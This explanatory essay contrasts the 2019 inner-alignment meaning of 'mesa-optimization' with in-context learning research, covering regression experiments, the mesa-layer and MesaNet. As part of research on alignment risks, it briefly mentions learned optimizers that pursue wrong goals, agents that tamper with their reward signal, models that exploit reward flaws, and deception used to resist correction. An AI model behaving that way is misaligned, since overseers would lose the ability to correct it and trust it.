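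Retargetability seems best treated as a matter of degree. Even software that computes gradients automatically accepts only certain kinds of function. At the less flexible end is a short linear regression program with the gradient of the squared error written in by hand. Changing the loss would require rewriting the program, yet most people would say that it runs gradient descent, and many would call it an optimizer. The trained attention layer is in much the same position, except that its gradient computation was learned in training.

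The charge that the label is empty is also weaker for this layer than for an arbitrary program. The same squared-error loss and the same learning rate account for the layer's predictions on thousands of prompts, so the loss is not a function made up afterwards to fit its behavior. Nostalgebraist accepted a careful version of the claim, that the transformers implement gradient descent on the squared error as a single fixed procedure, rather than implementing gradient descent in general and then applying it to the squared error.

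The question matters in practice because some proposals for inner alignment involve looking inside a trained model to find its objective, then checking it or replacing it with a better one. *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow?* warns that this is much harder if the model has no clean, explicit objective. Replacing the objective of an attention layer that takes a gradient step would mean rebuilding the layer.

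### The criteria one by one

The 2019 definitions yield three requirements. Training must have produced the system, the system must search, and it must represent its objective explicitly. Retargetability is not among them, but it provides a way to test the third, since an objective that exists as a separate part of a system should be possible to replace. A conventional chess program makes a useful comparison, because it passes where the transformers are weakest:

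| Criterion | One linear attention layer | Deeper transformers trained on regression | Conventional chess program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned | Yes | Yes | No, programmers wrote the search |
| Searches | One step, with no comparison of options | Probably, since estimates improve from layer to layer | Yes, it examines many moves |
| Explicit objective | No, only the gradient of one loss | Nobody has found one | Yes, a rule for evaluating positions |
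| Retargetable | Only to close relatives of the same loss | Unknown | Yes, by changing that rule |

The first criterion is the easiest to meet because nobody specified which algorithm the networks should use. The researchers' choices of task and architecture favored such an algorithm, which affects how likely other networks are to learn it, but these networks still learned it.

Whether an in-context learner meets the search part of the definition depends on its depth. The possible weights of a small linear model can serve as the search space, since Hubinger and colleagues allow almost any. A single layer takes only one step in this space. In the deeper networks that Fu and colleagues studied, each layer improved on the previous layer's estimate, about as fast as a second-order method would. This can reasonably be called search if gradient descent can, since gradient descent also doesn't evaluate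 a range of candidates side by side, as a chess program does.

The explicit objective is the main obstacle. A strict reader could ask the network to compute the value of its loss somewhere. That would be too much, because gradient descent needs only the slope and works just as well if nobody ever calculates the loss. A more reasonable demand is that something in the network should determine which loss it is reducing. Even that is difficult for the deeper networks trained on sequences, which seem to use most of their layers to correct the current state before a final gradient step. For the sequence 1, 2, 4, these layers would gradually solve $5x = 4$. Each update is a gradient step, but on the function

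$$2.5x^2 - 4x$$

which is smallest at $x = 0.8$ and does not measure any prediction error. The final gradient step then turns 0.8 into the least-squares prediction of 8. So one can say that the network minimizes the squared error or that its layers minimize this other function, and both are accurate. If the network represented its objective explicitly, there should be a fact about which of the two it contains.

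The deeper regression networks are mesa-optimizers under a loose reading of the 2019 definition, because training produced a process that reduces an identifiable loss step by step. The literal wording requires an explicit objective, and nobody has found one in these networks. The 2019 paper came close to the loose reading when it discussed meta-learning.

Language models are a different case because their prompts can specify almost any task. As nostalgebraist noted, a circuit with one fixed loss cannot explain in-context learning if the model has to infer its objective from the context. *No convincing evidence for gradient descent in activation space*, a later post responding to the same line of research, asks how a GPT model would determine the loss from a prompt in ordinary language, and whether it would run gradient descent on every prompt or only some. The regression experiments cannot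 resolve these questions because all their prompts used the same loss.

Leike suggests a more flexible candidate. He writes that if a user gives a language model an optimization problem in words and asks it to reason step by step, the model will use a learned optimizer to make progress. A user might list several train routes and ask for the fastest, then ask for the cheapest. Changing one word of the prompt changes the objective, while the model's way of comparing routes can stay the same. This comes closer to retargetable search than anything in the regression experiments. But much of the search would take place in the text the model writes, where each step can build on earlier ones, rather than within a single forward pass.

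## Can the objective learned in context differ from the training objective?

A mesa-optimizer in the 2019 sense is worrying because its objective may differ from the base objective. Transformers that learn to predict sequences give little reason for this worry. In *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, both objectives are squared prediction errors. Training changes the weights to reduce the transformer's prediction error, and the forward pass fits an internal linear model to reduce that model's error on the states read so far.

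### Why the two losses agree

Hubinger and colleagues summarize how the two levels relate in a pair of equations, which assume that the mesa-optimizer finds the best policy for its objective:

$$\theta^* = \arg\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\big(O_{\text{base}}(\pi_\theta)\big), \qquad \pi_\theta = \arg\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\big(O_{\text{mesa}}(\pi \mid \theta)\big)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, $\pi_\theta$ for the policy the network follows, and the two $O$s for the base objective and the mesa-objective. Training scores only the policy, so it can't distinguish between mesa-objectives that lead to the same policy. Seeking doors and seeking red things were two such objectives in the maze example.

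Sequence prediction leaves less room for this kind of ambiguity, because every sequence follows a new hidden rule. A network whose inner loss ignored part of the error would get the rule wrong on many sequences, which would raise its training loss. Some ambiguity remains, because different losses can favor the same rule. For the sequence 1, 2, 4, squared error and absolute error are both smallest at a weight of 2. But a network that used the wrong one would only handle noise or outliers less well.

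The base objective and the mesa-objective are losses of the same form, computed on different data. The base objective includes the error on the next state, while the mesa-objective includes only errors on earlier states, so a linear model can fit the past perfectly and still predict badly. For example, if each state is a list of two numbers, many matrices fit a single pair of consecutive states. Machine learning researchers would call choosing the wrong matrix a failure to generalize, and it involves no conflict between goals.

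Training may even favor an inner loss that differs from the base objective. The revised version of the 2023 paper adds to the mesa-objective a penalty on large weights, which the base objective lacks. Suppose the true weight comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the network sees one example, with an input of 1 and noise of variance 1. Least squares takes the observed value as its estimate of the weight, with an expected squared error of 1. A penalty of 1 halves the estimate and reduces the expected squared error to 0.5, so the penalized loss serves the base objective better here than an exact copy would.

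This differs from the mismatches that concern Hubinger and colleagues. One of their examples is a cleaning robot whose objective is to sweep dusty floors as often as possible. It does well in training, but after deployment it may scatter the dust again so that it can sweep the same floor twice. A network that fits a line to past states can't do anything similar, because it can change only the line and not the states.

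| | 2019 sense | In-context sense |
|---|---|---|
| What the optimizer adjusts | Its outputs, plans or policy | The parameters of a small internal model |
| Search space | For example, all routes through a maze | All possible weights of that model |
| How long the objective lasts | As long as the network's weights stay the same, across all its behavior | One prompt |
| Does it concern outcomes in the world? | Yes, in the cases that cause most concern | No, only the fit to data in the prompt |
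| What failure looks like | The system competently pursues the wrong goal | The system makes a poor prediction |

The entry on outcomes in the world follows Hubinger and colleagues, who say that optimizers are "of particular concern" when their objectives and methods generalize to the real world.

The contrast in how long the objective lasts is only partly right. The inner loss changes with every new state, but the rule that turns a sequence into a loss is part of the trained weights and stays the same across prompts. If anything here resembles a learned objective that can fail to carry over to new situations, it is this rule.

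### Regression with false pairs

The revised version of *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* tests the rule on unfamiliar data. The researchers took a seven-layer transformer trained only to predict sequences and, without changing its weights, gave it regression prompts. For each prompt, they drew a random orthogonal matrix $W^*$ and random inputs $x_i$, computed the targets $y_i = W^* x_i$, and arranged the inputs and targets in one sequence, $x_1, y_1, x_2, y_2$ and so on. They measured the error only on the targets.

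The error fell as the number of examples grew, so the network could learn from a format it had never seen in training. However, it did not learn as well as it could have, because its first layer binds each token to the one before it. This was correct for the training sequences, where each state led to the next, but in the regression prompts the layer also binds each target to the unrelated input that follows. With $n$ examples, this adds $n-1$ false pairs to the $n$ true ones.

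For an example with single numbers, take a true weight of 2 and the sequence 1, 2, −1, −2, which contains two examples:

| Pair | True example? | Input × target | Input squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | Yes | 2 | 1 |
| (2, −1) | No | −2 | 4 |
| (−1, −2) | Yes | 2 | 1 |

Least squares estimates the weight by dividing the sum of the products by the sum of the squares. The two true pairs give the correct weight, $4/2 = 2$, but all three pairs give $2/6 = 1/3$. A new input forms another false pair with the −2 before it. If the input is 1, the sums become 0 and 10, so the estimated weight is 0 and the prediction is 0 instead of 2.

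More examples do not solve the problem, because the products from the false pairs average to zero while their squares keep adding to the total. If the inputs have mean 0 and variance 1, a true pair adds 2 to the products and 1 to the squares on average, while a false pair adds 0 and 4. The estimate settles near $2/(1+4) = 0.4$. In the experiment, the matrices preserved the magnitude of their inputs, so both kinds of pair added equally to the squares. By the same calculation, least squares on all neighboring pairs would settle at half the correct matrix, and its squared error would stay at a quarter of the error from always answering zero. The researchers ran this version of least squares as a control, and its error curve resembled the transformer's.

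Both curves rose briefly before they fell. Earlier work had found the same pattern, called early ascent, in language models, and the researchers identify false pairs as one cause. Suppose the network has seen only the example (1, 2) and now receives the input −3, for which the correct answer is −6. The true pair (1, 2) and the false pair (2, −3) together give a weight of $-4/5$ and a prediction of 2.4. The squared error is about 71, compared with 36 for a network that ignored the example and answered 0. Some inputs do no harm (4 would fit the rule), but with so few examples, one false pair can outweigh the true one.

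The researchers then trained one extra token to separate the examples, a method called prompt tuning, and the error fell considerably. A trained prefix reduced it further for the first few examples. The worked example suggests one way a separator could help. If it acted like the number 0, it would replace the false pair (2, −1) with (2, 0) and (0, −1), and the estimate would rise from 1/3 to 2/3. A separator could help more if it also changed what the first layer copies.

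In another test, the examples switched to a new matrix partway through the sequence, and the network also learned the second task. The inner loss covers the whole prompt even after the task changes, so exact least squares would still count the old examples. If the first task gives the pair (1, 2) and the second gives (1, −2), the weight that best fits both is 0, which is wrong for each task.

### A wrong objective or the wrong data?

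One can read the experiment with false pairs as a small case of a learned objective that fails to transfer. In the worked example, the network does well by its own loss: half the sum of squared errors over all three pairs is about 4.2 at the wrong weight of 1/3 and 12.5 at the correct weight of 2. The network can still minimize a loss, but that loss no longer measures what the researchers want, much as the agent in the maze can still navigate but heads for red objects.

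Better optimization can even make the answers worse. With the example (1, 2) and the input −3, gradient descent from a weight of 0 with a learning rate of 0.1 predicts 1.2 after one step, 1.8 after two and 2.1 after three. Each step reduces the inner loss but moves the prediction further from −6. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes the same effect in an agent that plans with a learned model of its environment and a learned model of reward. If the reward model has a systematic bias, improving the environment model can make the agent pursue the wrong goal more competently.

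But the mesa-objective still agrees with the base objective here. In training, the base objective counts the error at every position, so on the sequence 1, 2, −1, −2 it would also count the error in predicting −1 from 2. Among models that use one weight throughout, a weight of 1/3 would then give the smallest total error. For the new test, the researchers changed the measure to count only the errors on the targets. Any gap is therefore between the base objective and what the researchers wanted there, which would be a problem of outer alignment in the 2019 terms.

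The least-squares control makes the same mistakes, and it would be odd to attribute them to a wrong objective, since they come from the wrong pairs it was given.

A more capable network could have noticed that every second transition was unpredictable and left those pairs out, which would have improved its predictions under either measure. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) distinguishes two kinds of failure in a new setting. In goal misgeneralization, the model has the capabilities it needs for the intended goal, but its behavior fits some other goal. If it lacks those capabilities, the failure is one of capability. Prompt tuning makes it less clear which kind of failure occurred here. A single trained token improved the results considerably, so the network's weights must already have contained much of what the regression required. But the researchers trained that token on the regression task,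 so it also gave the network information it had lacked.

The experiment is better described as a badly specified regression, because it doesn't show the network optimizing a loss that conflicts with the training loss. It still resembles the maze example in that training could not favor one of two rules over the other, because binding each state to its predecessor and binding each input to its own target were equivalent in the training sequences.

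Reinforcement learning has clearer cases of a wrong goal. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gave the first explicit examples in deep networks. In a well-known case, which *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes, an agent received a reward only for collecting a coin. During training, collecting the coin went together with reaching the end of the level, and the agent learned to go to the end instead of to the coin. The reward was correct, but the agent learned the wrong goal from it. This mistake determines where the agent goes, whereas the pairing mistake produces a bad prediction.

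*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) helps explain how ordinary training can leave such a goal in place. Suppose the coin is somewhere other than the end in one level out of a thousand. An agent that always runs to the end loses only 0.1% of the average reward, so training that gets close to the highest average may never correct it. Minimax regret training instead tries to reduce the agent's regret, or shortfall from the best possible result, in the situation where it is largest. The paper proves that goal misgeneralization is possible when training approximately maximizes the average reward, but not when it approximately minimizes the worst regret. In simple grid-world experiments, existing regret-based methods were more robust but did not always find the ideal policy.

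Researchers are also trying to predict which goal an agent will learn. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines agents from more than 100 training pipelines, each in over 250 environments unlike those in training. This line of work concerns how agents behave in new environments, so it addresses the 2019 worry about goals without settling whether the agents contain an optimizer that performs search.

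### Agents that learn from rewards in context

In-context learning comes closer to the original concern when the context includes rewards. *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the term in-context reinforcement learning for reinforcement learning that takes place in the forward pass, so that an agent improves as its context fills with information about the task. Wang and colleagues' recurrent network was an early example.

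An agent trained by meta-reinforcement learning can learn an algorithm very different from the one that trained it. *Causal Reasoning from Meta-reinforcement Learning* (2019) trained a recurrent network with a model-free method in the hope of producing an inner algorithm that reasons about cause and effect. A different algorithm need not have a different objective, but Hubinger and colleagues point out that a base optimizer's safety properties may not carry over to a mesa-optimizer.

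Suppose the agent in the maze also receives its past rewards as input, and all the doors in training are red. One possible agent relies on the rewards themselves. In a new maze with blue doors, it tries a red object, gets no reward, and starts looking for something else. Learning in context would correct a mistake that training had not ruled out. Another possible agent has the objective of reaching red things and uses rewards only as clues to where they are. It would keep going to red objects however often they gave no reward. If rewards and red things always appeared together in training, the two agents would have performed identically there.

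The agent that relies on rewards resembles what Hubinger and colleagues call corrigible alignment. A corrigibly aligned mesa-optimizer has an objective that refers to whatever it has learned about the base objective from its inputs, rather than a fixed copy of the base objective. Relying on rewards helps only if they keep coming and remain accurate. There may be none after deployment. An agent that cares about the reward signal itself could also gain by tampering with it, which *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* says can be seen as a kind of goal misgeneralization.

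The closest evidence of an agent that does not take up a new objective comes from *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026). It compares supervised meta-reinforcement learning, which trains an agent on a set of reward functions, with methods that aim to learn more general behavior. On three new objectives, the supervised agent did not follow the reward signal, while an agent using a more general method kept improving beyond the length of the training episodes.

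This shows that an agent can learn from some rewards in context but not others. The failure is goal misgeneralization only if the agent competently pursues some other goal, for example by heading for places that were rewarded in training. An agent that acts aimlessly under an unfamiliar reward has instead failed to generalize its capabilities.

Researchers disagree about whether rewards in the context matter much for large language models. *Reward Is Enough* (2025) argues that these models are in-context reinforcement learners. It also notes that most earlier work used small models trained from scratch for games or robotics, and that language models remained worse than standard algorithms at choosing between options with unknown rewards. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) warns that a model with fixed weights could adapt to feedback in its context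 and exploit flaws in a reward signal after deployment. Such a model would be following the given reward too closely, so the danger would come from a badly chosen reward.

In *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models use rewards given in context. They gave a model with 9 billion weights its own earlier attempts at programming problems and text-based science tasks, each with its score. The model did better with this record than without it. If it was learning from the scores, swapping the high and low ones should have removed the gain or made the model worse than it was without the record, but most of the gain remained. Replacing the scores with random ones or removing them made almost no difference.

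The researchers then showed six models the same five attempts at a problem with true, random or flipped scores. Of 360 combinations of model and problem, 213 showed no improvement over working without a record. In 133, the model improved, but did at least as well with random or flipped scores as with true ones. True scores gave the best results in only 14. This count probably makes rewards look less important than they are. Even if the scores had no effect, true scores should come out best by chance in at least a third of the 147 cases with an improvement, assuming no ties. So there were probably many ties, which the researchers counted as evidence that the reward didn't matter.

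Their measurements of copying are more informative. When they showed the 9-billion-weight model ten earlier attempts without scores, it reproduced the worst one in 3.1% of its new answers and the best one in 1.8%. With true scores, the figures were 2.5% and 3.0%, so the scores do shift the model toward copying better attempts. But Kwon and colleagues estimate that a score has only about 14% as much influence as the attempt's presence, and conclude that the models mostly imitate the attempts in their context.

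These results count against the idea that a language model adopts a reward as its objective just because it appears in the prompt. They cover small and mid-sized models that received raw records of their attempts, so larger models, or systems that first turn such records into written advice, might respond differently. The results also do not cover networks trained specifically to learn from rewards, such as Wang and colleagues' network.

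## How did "mesa" become the name of a network layer?

If the networks discussed so far had an optimization algorithm, they had learned it. *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* also introduced the mesa-layer, a network layer with such an algorithm built in by hand.

### Solving the regression in one layer

The deeper transformers in that paper seemed to spend most of their layers approaching a least-squares solution. The mesa-layer computes the solution directly. Like any attention layer, it turns each token into a key, a value and a query. It then treats the keys so far as inputs and the values as their targets, and finds the linear model that fits them best:

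$$W_t = \arg\min_W \; \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{t} \lVert v_i - W k_i \rVert^2 + \frac{1}{2\lambda}\lVert W \rVert^2$$

The last term is a penalty on large weights, and training sets its strength through $\lambda$. The layer's output is $W_t q_t$, the model's prediction for the current query. This is ridge regression, so the solution has a closed form:

$$W_t = \Big(\sum_{i=1}^{t} v_i k_i^\top\Big) R_t, \qquad R_t = \Big(\sum_{i=1}^{t} k_i k_i^\top + \frac{1}{\lambda} I\Big)^{-1}$$

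Suppose the keys are 1 and 2, the values are 2 and 4, and $\lambda$ is 1. The first sum is 10 and $R_t$ is $1/(5+1)$, so the weight is about 1.67 and the prediction for a query of 4 is 6.67. With $\lambda = 100$ the penalty hardly matters, and the prediction is 7.98.

The expensive part is the inverse. For keys of 128 numbers, inverting the matrix from scratch takes on the order of two million multiplications, and the layer needs a new inverse at every position. The researchers avoided this with the Sherman-Morrison formula, which updates the previous inverse when one new key arrives:

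$$R_t = R_{t-1} - \frac{R_{t-1} k_t k_t^\top R_{t-1}}{1 + k_t^\top R_{t-1} k_t}$$

In the example, $R$ starts at $\lambda = 1$. The first key changes it to $1 - 1/2 = 1/2$, and the second to $1/2 - 1/3 = 1/6$, the same result as before. Each update takes only tens of thousands of multiplications for keys of 128 numbers.

The recursion also saves memory when a model generates text. Softmax attention stores the key and value of every earlier token, whereas the mesa-layer stores two matrices of fixed size.

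In training, however, the recursion slows the mesa-layer down. The whole text is available from the start, so a transformer can process every position at once, which graphics processors do well. The mesa-layer has to work through the text one token at a time, because it can't compute $R_{500}$ until it has computed $R_{499}$.

### One gradient step, one step per token, or the exact answer

Other layers solve the same regression less thoroughly. Linear attention amounts to one gradient step from zero on all the pairs so far. DeltaNet, which Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber introduced in 2021, takes one gradient step per token, using only the error on the latest pair:

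$$W_t = W_{t-1} + \beta_t\,(v_t - W_{t-1}k_t)\,k_t^\top$$

This is the delta rule, an error-correcting rule from 1960, with $\beta_t$ as its learning rate. To see how the three layers differ, suppose that each has to store two associations. The key (1, 0) should give 1, and the key (0.6, 0.8) should give 0. With learning rates of 1 and no penalty, the layers return the following when the same keys come back as queries:

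| Layer | Weights | Answer for (1, 0) | Answer for (0.6, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear attention | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.6 |
| DeltaNet | (0.64, −0.48) | 0.64 | 0 |
| Mesa-layer | (1, −0.75) | 1 | 0 |
| Correct answer | | 1 | 0 |

Linear attention doesn't correct for the overlap between the keys. DeltaNet corrects its answer for the second key but makes its answer for the first less accurate. A second pass through both pairs would raise its answer for the first key to 0.87. The mesa-layer gets both right in one pass. It is optimal only among linear models, though, and with two-number keys, adding a third association would usually make its answers inexact too.

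### What the first tests showed

The researchers hoped the layer would also test their hypothesis about ordinary transformers. They argued that if these networks approximate least squares over many layers, adding a layer that solves it exactly should improve them.

On the synthetic sequences, the best model in the comparison had two attention layers, a softmax layer followed by a mesa-layer, and it predicted better than softmax transformers with seven. The softmax layer could easily copy each state into the next token, and the mesa-layer could then solve the regression. Networks with only mesa-layers generally did worse, and their token binding was less clear.

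This is weak evidence about ordinary transformers. Least squares is the right method for sequences that follow a linear rule, so a built-in solver should help on them whatever algorithm the other networks use. The researchers also noted that standard transformers approached the two-layer model's accuracy as they became deeper, but any method that improves with depth would move towards the best achievable predictions.

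In another experiment, every sequence followed the same hidden matrix, so a network had nothing to infer from the context. Even a single trained mesa-layer then beat least squares on the context, which suggests that training had stored the rule in its weights. For instance, if every sequence doubles at each step, training could set each value to twice its key. The solver would still run, and after the first state it would return a weight of about 2, but that answer would come from the trained weights.

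The first tests on English text, from a large collection called the Pile, were preliminary. Larger tests became possible only with a faster layer.

### MesaNet

Von Oswald, Scherrer and colleagues (2025), in *MesaNet*, found a way to train the layer in parallel. They no longer carry an inverse from one position to the next. Their layer keeps two running sums, $G_t$ for the products of values and keys and $H_t$ for the products of keys with themselves, and solves a separate equation for each query:

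$$(H_t + \Lambda)\,x_t = q_t, \qquad \text{output} = G_t x_t$$

Here $\Lambda$ is the penalty. The sums don't depend on the solution at the previous position, so the layer can process many positions at once. It processes them in chunks and stores the sums only at the start of each chunk to save memory.

The solver is the conjugate gradient method, which approaches $x_t$ in steps and calculates the size of each step from the equation. For $5x = 4$, its first step from zero reaches the solution, 0.8. With the fixed step size of 0.1, the earlier example had reached only 0.75 after four steps. Equations with more unknowns usually take more steps. Most of the computation in each step is a multiplication by $H_t$, which has the same form as linear attention, so existing fast software can do it. The layer then uses $x_t$ as the query for ordinary linear attention. Probes of the deeper transformers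 from 2023 had suggested that they used a similar procedure.

The new layer can also forget older pairs gradually, by multiplying both sums by a number between 0 and 1 at each token. This helps after a change of task, such as the earlier switch from (1, 2) to (1, −2), where plain least squares gave a weight of 0. Scaling the first pair down to a tenth gives a weight of about −1.64 instead. In the recursive version, forgetting made the calculation unstable because the penalty shrank along with the old data. With a factor of 0.9 per token, the penalty falls to about 0.003% of its original strength after 100 tokens.

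Von Oswald, Scherrer and colleagues trained models with 140 million, 440 million and 1 billion weights on up to 50 billion tokens of text. For a fair comparison, they gave every model the same architecture and data, changed only the layer that combines information across positions, and tuned the learning rate of each model separately. One measure was perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. A perplexity of 10 corresponds to being as uncertain as a choice between 10 equally likely tokens. These are some of the results for the largest models:

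| Layer | Perplexity on government reports | Global reasoning (%) | In-context recall (%) | Unscrambling words (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gated linear attention | 9.99 | 44.3 | 39.6 | 7.3 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 9.88 | 44.8 | 39.5 | 8.9 |
| Mesa | 9.80 | 45.0 | 41.8 | 10.1 |
| Softmax attention | 9.69 | 45.5 | 52.3 | 7.0 |

The first three layers all have some form of forgetting, so they can be compared fairly directly on how thoroughly each solves its regression. Better solutions improved perplexity only slightly, with the mesa-layer ahead of Gated DeltaNet by less than 1%. Its lead was clearer in recalling facts from earlier in the text and in unscrambling words after 100 examples in the prompt.

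Softmax attention was far ahead in recall because it can look up any earlier token, while the other layers have to compress the whole text into matrices of fixed size. This gap is also a reason to doubt that softmax transformers mainly solve a linear regression when they process ordinary text, since the mesa layer, which does solve one, falls well short of them at recall, a basic use of context.

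Average perplexity hides a difference between early and late tokens. Most of the recurrent layers, which read text with a fixed-size memory, predicted better than softmax attention near the start of a text but worse later. The mesa-layer kept its advantage beyond the first 512 tokens. Some popular benchmarks hardly test the use of context. A transformer whose attention reached back only four tokens scored 49.6% on a group of reasoning tests, compared with 51.6% for one with full attention. The researchers therefore reported these tests separately from the "global" ones in the table, on which attending further back clearly helped.

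The researchers considered the added computation MesaNet's biggest shortcoming. With $k$ solver steps, the layer needs roughly $k$ times as many operations as linear attention, and the models in the table used 30 steps. Some queries need fewer steps than others, so the researchers also let the solver stop once its error was small enough, which reduced the average to about nine steps without making the predictions worse. In nearly every layer, one or two attention heads needed more steps as the text grew longer, and cutting the number of steps equally for all heads worsened predictions most for late tokens. Text generation does not slow down in proportion to the extra operations, because its speed depends largely on moving data in and out of memory. In the researchers' tests, MesaNet generated text about as fast as other models with linear attention and faster than the transformer.

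The original layer would have been a poor choice at this scale. With 400 million weights, it trained ten times more slowly, and its perplexity was about 3.2 points higher because it could not be trained with forgetting.

### An optimizer by design

In 2019, "mesa" described an optimizer that training had produced without anyone designing it, but the optimizer in a mesa-layer is designed before training starts. Its designers chose the squared error, the penalty and the method of solution, so the layer has an explicit objective, which nobody has found in trained transformers. Like a conventional chess program, however, it does not meet the requirement that training produce the optimizer.

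The name "mesa-layer" is awkward even in the terms of the paper that introduced it. The revised version of *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* contrasts a "mesa-optimizer" with a mechanism "inherent to the model", and the solver in a mesa-layer is built in. The name makes more sense as a reference to the layer's origin, since it replaces a chain of layers that seemed to have learned to do the same job.

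Training decides which keys and values the solver fits. For the sequence 1, 2, 4, training could make each state a key and the next state its value. The regression then gives a weight of 2 and predicts 8 from the query 4. If training swapped the keys and values, the same solver would find a weight of 1/2 and return 2, the state before the current one. Von Oswald and colleagues connect this to the work of Hubinger and colleagues, writing that training discovers the objectives, "though not the optimizers themselves".

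That is fair if "objective" includes the data in the loss. But the form of the loss is fixed, so training cannot make a mesa-layer minimize the absolute error between its values and predictions. The designers could choose a different loss, but they would also need a different solver, because the conjugate gradient method relies on a quadratic loss.

The objective was only implicit in the trained layers of 2022, but a mesa-layer's loss and solver are written explicitly in its code. The 2023 researchers pointed out that this makes the layer easier to interpret than a stack of trained attention layers. The rest of the network is no easier to interpret, however. A MesaNet contains many mesa-layers with nonlinear networks between them, and a mesa-optimizer in the 2019 sense could in principle still develop across the whole network.

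### The same mathematics under other names

The equations don't require the name "mesa". Earlier in 2023, Garnelo and Czarnecki had described the same calculation without the restriction to earlier tokens, and called it an intention layer. The full title of MesaNet calls its method "test-time training", a term for models that fit some of their parameters to the input while in use. Wang, Shi and Fox introduced a related name, "test-time regression", in a 2025 framework that describes linear attention, DeltaNet and similar layers as different ways to fit values to keys. That name describes what such a layer computes without implying whether training or a designer put the algorithm there. Atlas, another design from 2025, fits its model to a sliding window of recent tokens. Von Oswald and colleagues regard it as a variant of the mesa-layer, though its name doesn't show the connection.

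Both vocabularies were still in use in 2026. *Preconditioned DeltaNet* (2026) discusses "test-time training, mesa optimization, and online learning" under a single heading. It classifies the layers by how they approach the regression. Linear attention takes one gradient step on the whole sequence, DeltaNet takes one per pair, and MesaNet takes several conjugate gradient steps. The paper names its own layer after preconditioning.

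*Retrieval-Centric Deep Learning in Growing Nonparametric Neural Networks* (2026) keeps the name "mesa-layer" but uses the layer in a new way, to train networks. Dai and colleagues had used the identity between gradient updates to a linear layer and linear attention over past training inputs. The 2026 paper replaces that linear attention with a mesa-layer, whose extra inverse matrix corrects for curvature. This gives an approximate second-order method for training a deep network, or an exact Newton step if the model is a single linear layer. In the 2019 terminology, this training method would be a base optimizer.

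## What confusion has the double use caused?

Someone who looks up "mesa-optimization" can find conflicting answers about whether existing models do it. Around June 2025, Wikipedia's *Mesa-optimization* called it "an emergent property of widely-used models". TDWI's *Understanding Mesa-Optimization* (2026), an explainer from a training organization for data professionals, says there is "no clear evidence" that current language models are mesa-optimizers in the precise sense. The answers differ because the Wikipedia article relies on a paper about the in-context sense, while TDWI's explainer uses only the 2019 sense.

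Few mistakes are documented, though. The clearest is in the Wikipedia article. Most of the other cases are loose citations that conflate the two senses without much effect on the surrounding argument.

### Which sense recent texts use

Seven texts from 2024 to 2026 give an idea of how different fields use the word. *AI Deception* (2025) surveys how AI systems deceive people, and *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) examines how much tests of a model's behavior can establish. *Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) proposes external rules and sanctions for groups of AI agents. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) reviews open problems in safety research. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) introduces neural networks to scientists, and *Evolving Prompts In-Context* (2025) is about finding better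 prompts automatically. The seventh text is the theoretical paper by Zheng and colleagues.

| Text | Sense | What the word refers to |
|---|---|---|
| *AI Deception* | 2019 | A learned optimizer with its own objective, which may use deception to resist correction |
| *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* | 2019 | A model that may pursue a stand-in for the base objective |
| *Deep Learning for Physicists* | 2019 | A model that searches for good answers, for example by planning |
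| Pierucci and colleagues | 2019, but also cites in-context papers | Internal optimizers whose objectives diverge from the training goal |
| *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* | In-context, but also cites the 2019 paper | A possible explanation of in-context learning |
| *Evolving Prompts In-Context* | In-context | A group of theories about in-context learning |
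| Zheng and colleagues | In-context | A forward pass that amounts to optimizing an inner objective |

These texts came from searches for the word, not a random sample, so counting them doesn't show how common each sense is. Including papers about the mesa-layer and related methods would add more examples of the in-context sense. Still, the sense mostly depends on the field, and most of the texts explain the term, so a careful reader of any one of them would rarely misunderstand it.

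Confusion arises when readers carry a claim from one text to another. *Deep Learning for Physicists* notes that mesa-optimization can arise in any flexible model trained by gradient descent, including one that predicts the next word. There, the term refers to a model that plans its answers and may have an objective different from the training loss. In the in-context sense, the same claim is close to an experimental result, since *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* found such algorithms in small networks that predict the next state of a sequence, but those networks are little evidence for the claim in the physics text's sense.

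### From regression to goals

The Wikipedia article opens by describing a mesa-optimizer as a system that "actively optimizes for its own internal goals". It later reports Zheng and colleagues' result that a linear transformer can learn one step of gradient descent on a least-squares loss, and takes this as evidence that mesa-optimization is more than a theoretical concern. The opening description uses the 2019 sense of the term, but some transformers count as mesa-optimizers here only in the in-context sense. Together, the two passages seem to imply that some transformers have goals of their own, but only because the term changes meaning between them.

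Zheng and colleagues' layer only fits a linear rule to the states it has read. Even a badly fitted rule is irrelevant to the article's concern, which is about models that behave well in training and pursue a different goal after deployment.

The phrase "widely-used models" is a separate mistake. The proof covers only a single linear attention layer, and only on some data, while the language models people use have many softmax layers and train on text. The argument about goals would still fail if researchers found gradient steps on a least-squares loss inside a large language model, because this would show how the model makes some of its predictions but not whether it has goals.

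The article also contradicts itself. Current systems are mesa-optimizers in one section, but a later section contrasts mesa-optimizers with "current systems", which supposedly optimize only indirectly by performing well on tasks. Each statement makes some sense if the reader gives "mesa-optimizer" a different meaning in each section.

The article's references suggest how this happened. Of the ten, the only machine learning papers are *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* and the one by Zheng and colleagues. The article cites forum pages, blogs and two books for the definition and the safety concerns, and does not cite *Risks from Learned Optimization*, which coined the term. Nine references have the same retrieval date, 19 June 2025. An editor in a hurry who searched for research papers with "mesa-optimization" in the title would have found the in-context papers but missed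 *Risks from Learned Optimization*. If this guess is right, poor sourcing contributed as much as the double use did.

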